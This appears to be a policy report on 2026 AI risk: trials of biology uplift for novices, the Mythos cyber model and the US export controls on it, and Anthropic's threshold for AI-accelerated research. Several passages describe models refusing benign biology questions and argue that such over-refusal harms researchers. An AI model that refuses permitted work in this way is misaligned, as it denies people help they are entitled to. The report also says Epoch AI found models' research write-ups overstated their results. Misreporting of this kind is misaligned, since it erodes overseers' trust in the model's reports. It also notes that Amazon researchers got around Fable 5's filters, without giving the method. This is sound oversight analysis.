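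Beginners also get less out of a model than it can offer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than beginners who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose it. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

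The third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), started from the common view that an untrained person usually lacks skill rather than knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this view against the Active Site participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the DNA task, which began with planning that needed only a computer.

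In the original count, 56 people in the AI group got an important part of the planning right, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most lacked laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the laboratory success rate from 21% to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, but the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made the same mistakes.

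The 41% rate may be too high for the rest of the group, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. If it applied to all 60 people who requested materials, correct advice would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12. That is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis, and the predictions may be too low.

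Only a repeat of the trial with current models would settle this. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. But their success is evidence of uplift only if people without AI do worse. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the trial's planners had expected to be hard for untrained people.

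### Safeguards without proof of danger

In 2025 AI developers added safeguards for biology because they could not rule out serious uplift. A regulator, by contrast, usually has to show that a product is harmful before restricting it. Anthropic added such safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May, partly because its own trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

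The argument for reversing the burden depends on what tests can show. When models scored below experts on biology tests, a developer could reasonably conclude that they would be little help to an attacker. Once models overtook the experts, the tests no longer supported that conclusion, though a high score did not prove danger either. A trial could provide better evidence, but a co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that four new frontier models came out during that trial. Effective safeguards also take months to build, so a company that started work on them only after a trial had found serious uplift would have to delay its models or release them unprotected.

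The author accepts that a company can sometimes release a model first and run the trial later. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards afterwards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the burden of proof before release should be heavier for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

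AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argued for immediate action when o3's test score came out. It proposed filters for ordinary users and a vetting process to exempt legitimate researchers. It also claimed that public models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people would gain skills that only a few hundred virologists had before. The trial is strong evidence against that claim, since about 95% of the people with AI failed at a simplified version of the work in a laboratory equipped for them. The proposal is still reasonable, because filters can be worth having even if the risk is much smaller.

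An outbreak in the forecasters' survey meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If safeguards halved the revised risk of 0.2% a year, they would prevent an average of about 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage a year, or ten times as much if the outbreak were ten times as bad. Halving the risk is probably optimistic, because the 0.2% includes accidents and attacks that involve no AI. But if refusals caused a four-day delay to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, about 110 more people would die. Safeguards that block ordinary research could easily do more harm than good.

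### What the safeguards block

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures this with 542 questions in three tiers. SecureBio thinks developers should restrict the few most dangerous topics, open other risky research to verified scientists, and answer questions about ordinary biology for everyone. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign questions in October 2026 and about 57% by early November, so a researcher it refused in October could have received an answer a few weeks later.

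A researcher's blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), describes a test question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis, written by Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Several open-weight models answered, and Quick gave their two best answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, but it illustrates the serious objection that filters on closed models mostly burden honest researchers if people can download a model that is about as good without them.

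The first survey's estimate of what safeguards could achieve assumed that frontier models would stay closed. Filters on closed models therefore become less useful as open models catch up. They were also weak in mid-2025, when 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them. Screening orders for synthetic DNA works whichever model a customer has used, if any, so a government worried about open models should probably give it priority. Unlike filters, though, screening needs a law to bind every seller, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, criticizes gaps in the American rules.

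Gounder discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The scientists already had training, so a trial of beginners provides little evidence about how much AI could help them. Their training also makes vetting harder, because credentials are evidence of a scientist's ability but not of their intentions.

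### When to tighten or relax them

No trial can prove that uplift is zero, so a company that keeps its safeguards until it can rule out uplift will keep them forever. Even an eight-week trial with 153 participants could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase. A company can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which results would justify stricter or looser safeguards, as developers do in their if-then commitments.

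Forecasters in the second survey said that if a repeat trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A trial the size of Active Site's would have about a 95% chance of detecting a difference that large, so a developer could use that result as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A smaller difference, such as 7% against 5%, would be a poor trigger because a trial of that size would usually miss it.

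For the same reason, one trial without a significant difference would not justify removing all safeguards. It could justify narrowing them to the most dangerous topics, particularly if the AI group also gained little on the individual tasks. The developer would have to repeat the trial as models improved, and METR suggests about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost about $3.8 million at the same price. Several companies could share that cost.

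## Cyberattack capabilities and US control of model releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to organizations that would use it for defense. Within three months, the US government had ordered a voluntary system for reviewing such models, made Anthropic withdraw two newer ones, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. Congress had passed no law for reviewing AI models, so officials relied on requests and export controls. They acted much faster than a legislature could have, but did not publish their reasons or criteria.

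### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had checked five million times.

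Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to fix their own products before less careful developers had equally capable models. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

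A company can gain from making its model sound powerful, so independent tests were important. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level security tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

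The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected systems once it had access to them, but they don't show what it could do against a well-defended network.

### How far the model exceeded expectations

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter time horizon than METR's usual one. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months.

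Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Seven months later, that would have risen to about 30 minutes on the slower trend and about 45 on the faster one. Mythos Preview instead completed all six of the institute's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison is rough because there were only six tasks and the institute had timed people on them only a few times. But the model was so far above both trends that better timings would probably not change that result. The institute could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

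The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, came out in February, two months before Anthropic announced its model. It found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger, and that AI's effect on the number of attacks was unknown. It also warned that tests before release can miss what a model can do. The report fairly summarized the published evidence, but it could not cover that model. An official who treated it as a forecast for 2026 would have expected more time to prepare.

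### The June executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

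A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90, so a model held back for three months could be outdated at launch.

The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These parts received less attention than the testing framework, although they deal more directly with the shortage of people to fix software.

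The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the order could not have done so without statutory support, and that courts would have blocked the attempt. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the framework had the right structure but should have been mandatory.

### The export controls on Anthropic

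On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. On June 12 the company received a government letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

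The letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's filters and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

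On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Four days later the department withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that exporting the models no longer required a license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had meanwhile promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research.

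Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing the danger was small. The government may have had evidence it did not share. But if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to reduce the danger, because an attacker could have used one of the others. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

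OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but cooperated to get a wider release sooner. The administration approved that release by July 8.

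Officials showed the finished framework to invited companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not intend to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the government's review, a developer must keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Various officials conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

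In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the government still had not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments.

### Was this a licensing system?

Conner's Lawfare article called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the government was deciding what standards models had to meet, who got them first and when the public could have them. After the action against Anthropic, no developer could be sure that complying with a government request was voluntary.

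Some critics on the right agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime on the day OpenAI limited its release. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, instead saw the order as formalizing what OpenAI and others already did when they gave trusted defenders early access to new models.

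The term "licensing" is literally correct for Anthropic between June 12 and June 30, when it needed a license to let foreigners use two of its models. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, which said it acted at the government's request. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. If a developer declined a request and released its model without punishment, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary. Until that happens, the secrecy of the rules supports Conner's case, because a company that has never seen them cannot tell whether a request is a recommendation or a condition.

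### Speed against legality

The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. The department probably used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the department privately tell a company that an activity requires a license because it may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent chip makers letters of this kind about particular customers in China, but had never used one to bar every foreign national from a commercial AI model.

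The power was available and quick to use, but badly suited to the problem. It controls where a product goes and who receives it, whereas a flaw in Fable 5's filters would be just as dangerous if an American criminal exploited it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The government was also in a separate legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk, so outsiders could not tell whether the administration was worried about security or punishing a company it disliked.

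A law written in advance could have allowed the same speed with better protections. The table compares what happened with one hypothetical version.

| | June 2026 | A law prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | Not published | A published threshold for dangerous ability |
| Explanation | A letter without specifics | Confidential details for the developer within a day, and a public summary later |
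| Scope | Every foreign national, so in practice every user | The narrowest restriction that contains the danger |
| Duration | No published end date | Ten days, unless officials renew it with new evidence |
| Appeal | No published procedure | A prompt hearing before a judge |
| Other developers | No published standard | The same test for every model with the same ability |

Under this law, the department could still have acted on June 12, because for a few hours nobody could be sure how much the bypass exposed. But it would have had to compare Fable 5 with models already on sale. Anthropic reported its first such comparison that day. If government testers had confirmed the result, the restriction would have ended by June 22, and perhaps within a day or two.

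The law's threshold would be hard to write. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. This is a sensible start, but the first criterion compares each bypass only with existing tools, so if each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow without ever triggering the law. Legislators would need to add a fixed level of ability that always justifies action.

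There is some case for secrecy. Publishing the details of a bypass would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on a published test. Semafor also argued in the government's defense that methods for testing these models barely exist, so it has little to hide. Officials could still publish who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts the idea of review before release but criticizes the lack of published criteria for choosing who gets access.

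The Center for American Progress proposed a law that would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statute. State transparency laws such as SB 53 don't give officials that power. The EU's AI Act lets officials restrict models under public rules, but legislators needed three years to pass it.

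### Why the time needed to install fixes decides who gains

Attackers and defenders both start by finding security flaws, so nobody can block the dangerous uses of that skill without losing many of the useful ones. Filters like Fable 5's therefore block legitimate security work too.

It is hard to say in general whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on paired tasks of attacking and repairing the same software, including programs whose flaws were not public. Some agents were better at attack and others at repair, and the result also varied with the software. Some repairs stopped the first attack but failed against a later one, so defenders need time to test fixes as well as write them.

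Even a perfect fix protects nobody until people install it. Publishing it also tells attackers that a flaw exists, so from that moment the two sides are racing. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the fix every *h* days, and attackers need *a* days to begin using the flaw. The share of systems still exposed when attacks start is

exposed share = (1/2)^(*a*/*h*)

The table uses invented figures to show how much the result depends on both numbers.

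| Attacks begin after | Half of remaining systems install the fix every | Still exposed when attacks begin |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 7 days | 6% |
| 2 days | 7 days | 82% |
| 2 days | 1 day | 25% |

If AI cuts the attackers' time from four weeks to two days and nothing else changes, the exposed share rises from 6% to 82%. Defenders can use AI to write fixes faster, but that does not lower the share, because the table counts time only from a fix's release. To lower it, they also have to install fixes faster. A cloud company can update its own servers in hours, while a hospital may first have to check that an update won't stop a medical device from working.

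Writing the fixes was also a bottleneck in April, which matters because finding flaws faster makes software safer only if maintainers can keep up. According to the website Mostly Serious, Anthropic said that fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were fully patched when the company published its technical account. Some delay is normal for newly reported flaws, but software maintainers, many of them volunteers, had suddenly received far more reports than they could handle.

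### When word gets out before the fix

The formula assumes that attackers learn about a flaw only when the fix comes out, so defenders have to keep the flaw secret until then. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it withheld the details of many flaws that still had no fix. It published cryptographic hashes of those details instead, which let the company prove later what it knew at the time without revealing it early.

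Suppose word of a flaw in widely used web software leaks four days before the fix is ready, and attackers need two days to begin using it. Every site that runs the software is then exposed for the last two days before the fix, however quickly its owner normally installs updates. Owners can only limit access to their sites or switch off the affected software, which disrupts service even if no attack follows. If half of the sites still without the fix install it every seven days, about 61% remain exposed five days after its release.

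If those five days pass without reports of a large attack, officials could not tell from that alone whether the fears were exaggerated or the quick response prevented a disaster. Site owners might have updated much faster than usual because of the publicity, or attackers might have preferred quiet break-ins that nobody had yet noticed. The federal clearinghouse could help separate these explanations by surveying how many sites had installed the fix each day.

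### Early access for defenders and the objections to it

The argument for letting defenders use a model first follows from the race to install fixes. If defenders can find a flaw, then write and test a fix before attackers have a comparable model, the only remaining delay is installation. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement. Even a temporary head start is useful, because a flaw stays fixed once the fix is installed everywhere.

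The partners' lead may be short, though. By June 12 Anthropic described GPT-5.5 as widely available. That model had completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in its first tests. On this one measure, Anthropic's partners had a lead of about two months at most. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, so the partners kept some advantage.

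One objection is that early access favors large companies. Anthropic's main partners include some of the richest firms in the world, and a small software maker that competes with them has to wait. Only participating companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, know the details of the government's framework, according to TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The problem depends partly on how access is designed. Anthropic included open-source groups from the start, and in October it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. A fair system would choose partners by how many people depend on their software and publish that rule.

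Secrecy makes the competition problem worse. Conner pointed out that an administration could, in theory, secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a published list of partners would rule it out. Allied countries have a similar worry. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access as fragmented and ad hoc. Much of the software Americans use is maintained abroad, so shutting out foreign defenders also leaves American systems less safe.

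The most serious objection is that the framework leaves out open-weight models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that attackers can run such models on their own computers, where developers cannot monitor or block their use. A new law would not easily fill the gap. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain points.

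If open models reach the same ability some months after closed ones, a review of closed models can delay attackers by those months at most. A 30-day review is then nearly worthless unless defenders use the time to fix and update software. For a government with limited money, paying maintainers to write fixes and helping hospitals and utilities install them would probably do more good than a longer review, and would help against attacks made with any model.

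## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Meeting the threshold did not oblige the company to stop or slow down.

In 2026, the US government reviewed new models shortly before release, too late to affect developers' earlier internal use of them. Rules on *automated AI research*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, have so far come mostly from the companies themselves.

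### How an if-then commitment works

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated *capability threshold*. For example, Anthropic promises to filter a model's answers and guard the model against theft if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. People who disagree about when a model will be able to do that can still agree on the promise.

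To make such a promise, a company specifies a threshold, a way to test whether a model has reached it, the required safeguard, and the people who will judge the results. It also has to say what it will do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready, because otherwise it can miss its own deadline and carry on as before.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. GovAI adds that such company frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

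Anthropic's first policy had no separate threshold for AI research. The company later added one and revised it repeatedly, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026) and the policy's changelog.

| Date | Change to the threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added, for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
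| February 2026 | Dramatic acceleration means two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| April 2026 | Clarified: the doubling is of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes |

The rest of the policy became less specific over the same period. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often. In February 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models would need and asked instead for a strong argument that the risk was low. Both changes make sense when models improve quickly, but they make it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken a promise.

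Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the AI research thresholds, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. The timing is a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to approve such changes, though it doesn't show that the company rewrote the policy to avoid the threshold.

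### What counts as doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways for models to meet the threshold. The first is full automation, where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", where Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI gave such help. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

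In the policy's example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of this growth into one, for 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical work on AI development, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It will test its models for dangerous tendencies, try to outdo outside bug hunters at finding weaknesses in its filters, and report on all of this with at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic recommends stricter standards for the industry but does not promise to meet them alone. Under these standards, for example, a developer should be able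 to argue convincingly that even thieves backed by a powerful state could not misuse its models, and that even its own chief executive could not get around its internal limits.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. If Anthropic justifies continuing largely by citing the risks other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, must approve the report too.

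### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team used internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, as well as about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. The team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

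The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each from the day most employees could use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump with Claude Mythos could explain the public models' scores alone, but that this explanation is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included.

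| Analysis | Speed of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The baseline is also a problem. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. The policy compares the present with the *fastest* sustained period before AI helped much. If progress in that period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

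METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

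Readers cannot check the 80% figure because the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could at least disclose where a redaction affected its findings. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That is a serious argument against publication, because a published method for speeding up AI research could spread the danger, but it is not a reason to withhold the evidence from a government that would keep it confidential.

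### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the point that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithmic progress has to become two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, a simple economic model gives

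speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed takes nine times as much effective labor, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The square root is an assumption. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed would take about five times as much labor, not nine. Cotra finds support in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times. But the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had questioned an earlier staff estimate of a fourfold gain, asking what the question was and how long people had spent answering it (Redwood Research's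 *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*).

The amount of code is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption is a weak point because AI can easily write more code than a task needs.

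### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to mid-July. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

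The uncertainty is too wide to meaningfully distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested, and would have made it clear that the threshold was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

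METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it reviewed the company's February report. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but not the evidence for it. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic six months later. Both reviews depended on private information, so someone with only the public reports could not have made the same criticisms in full.

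### A duty triggered by a forecast

In its first amended prospectus for going public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the second amendment, on November 10, said the company had met it. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also took future models into account.

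The outcome depended on the word "expect" in the policy. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Reading that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that progress had really doubled. A rule that required proof of a doubling would not have taken effect, but one that required only a plausible case would have, perhaps as early as July on METR's account. The standard of proof therefore mattered more than any small improvement in the measurement.

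Safeguards take time to build, which is a good reason to act on the forecast. If a new security system takes a year to build and the pace of progress has doubled by the time work starts, models will improve as much during that year as they used to in two. Waiting for certainty adds to the delay, because even a year of data after October 2025 left a wide interval.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation because the company has redacted the forecasts behind it. Anthropic could have used the same word to announce the threshold earlier or later, and it has reasons to do either, since rapid research may impress investors while crossing a danger threshold may alarm regulators. The statement is somewhat more credible because it appears in a securities filing, and investors can sue over misleading statements in such filings.

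The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic had already launched its security research projects by April. The policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's assessment is that Mythos 5.2 has not. The policy is unclear about whether a decision about future models requires an outside review of current ones. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last.

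### Why AI can speed up research it cannot do alone

Shortly before METR's assessment, two studies found AI much less capable at research. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

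In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, though the failures are consistent with Epoch AI's.

These studies tested whether AI can do research alone, which is close to full automation, the policy's first route to the threshold. METR measured the second route, how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic had similarly claimed in an essay, *When AI builds itself*, that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment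 but was much weaker at choosing goals.

Suppose a research project takes a person ten days: eight for programming and running experiments, and two for choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI does the programming and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days, and the researcher can finish about 3.6 times as many projects. The same AI working alone might choose the wrong question and produce nothing useful.

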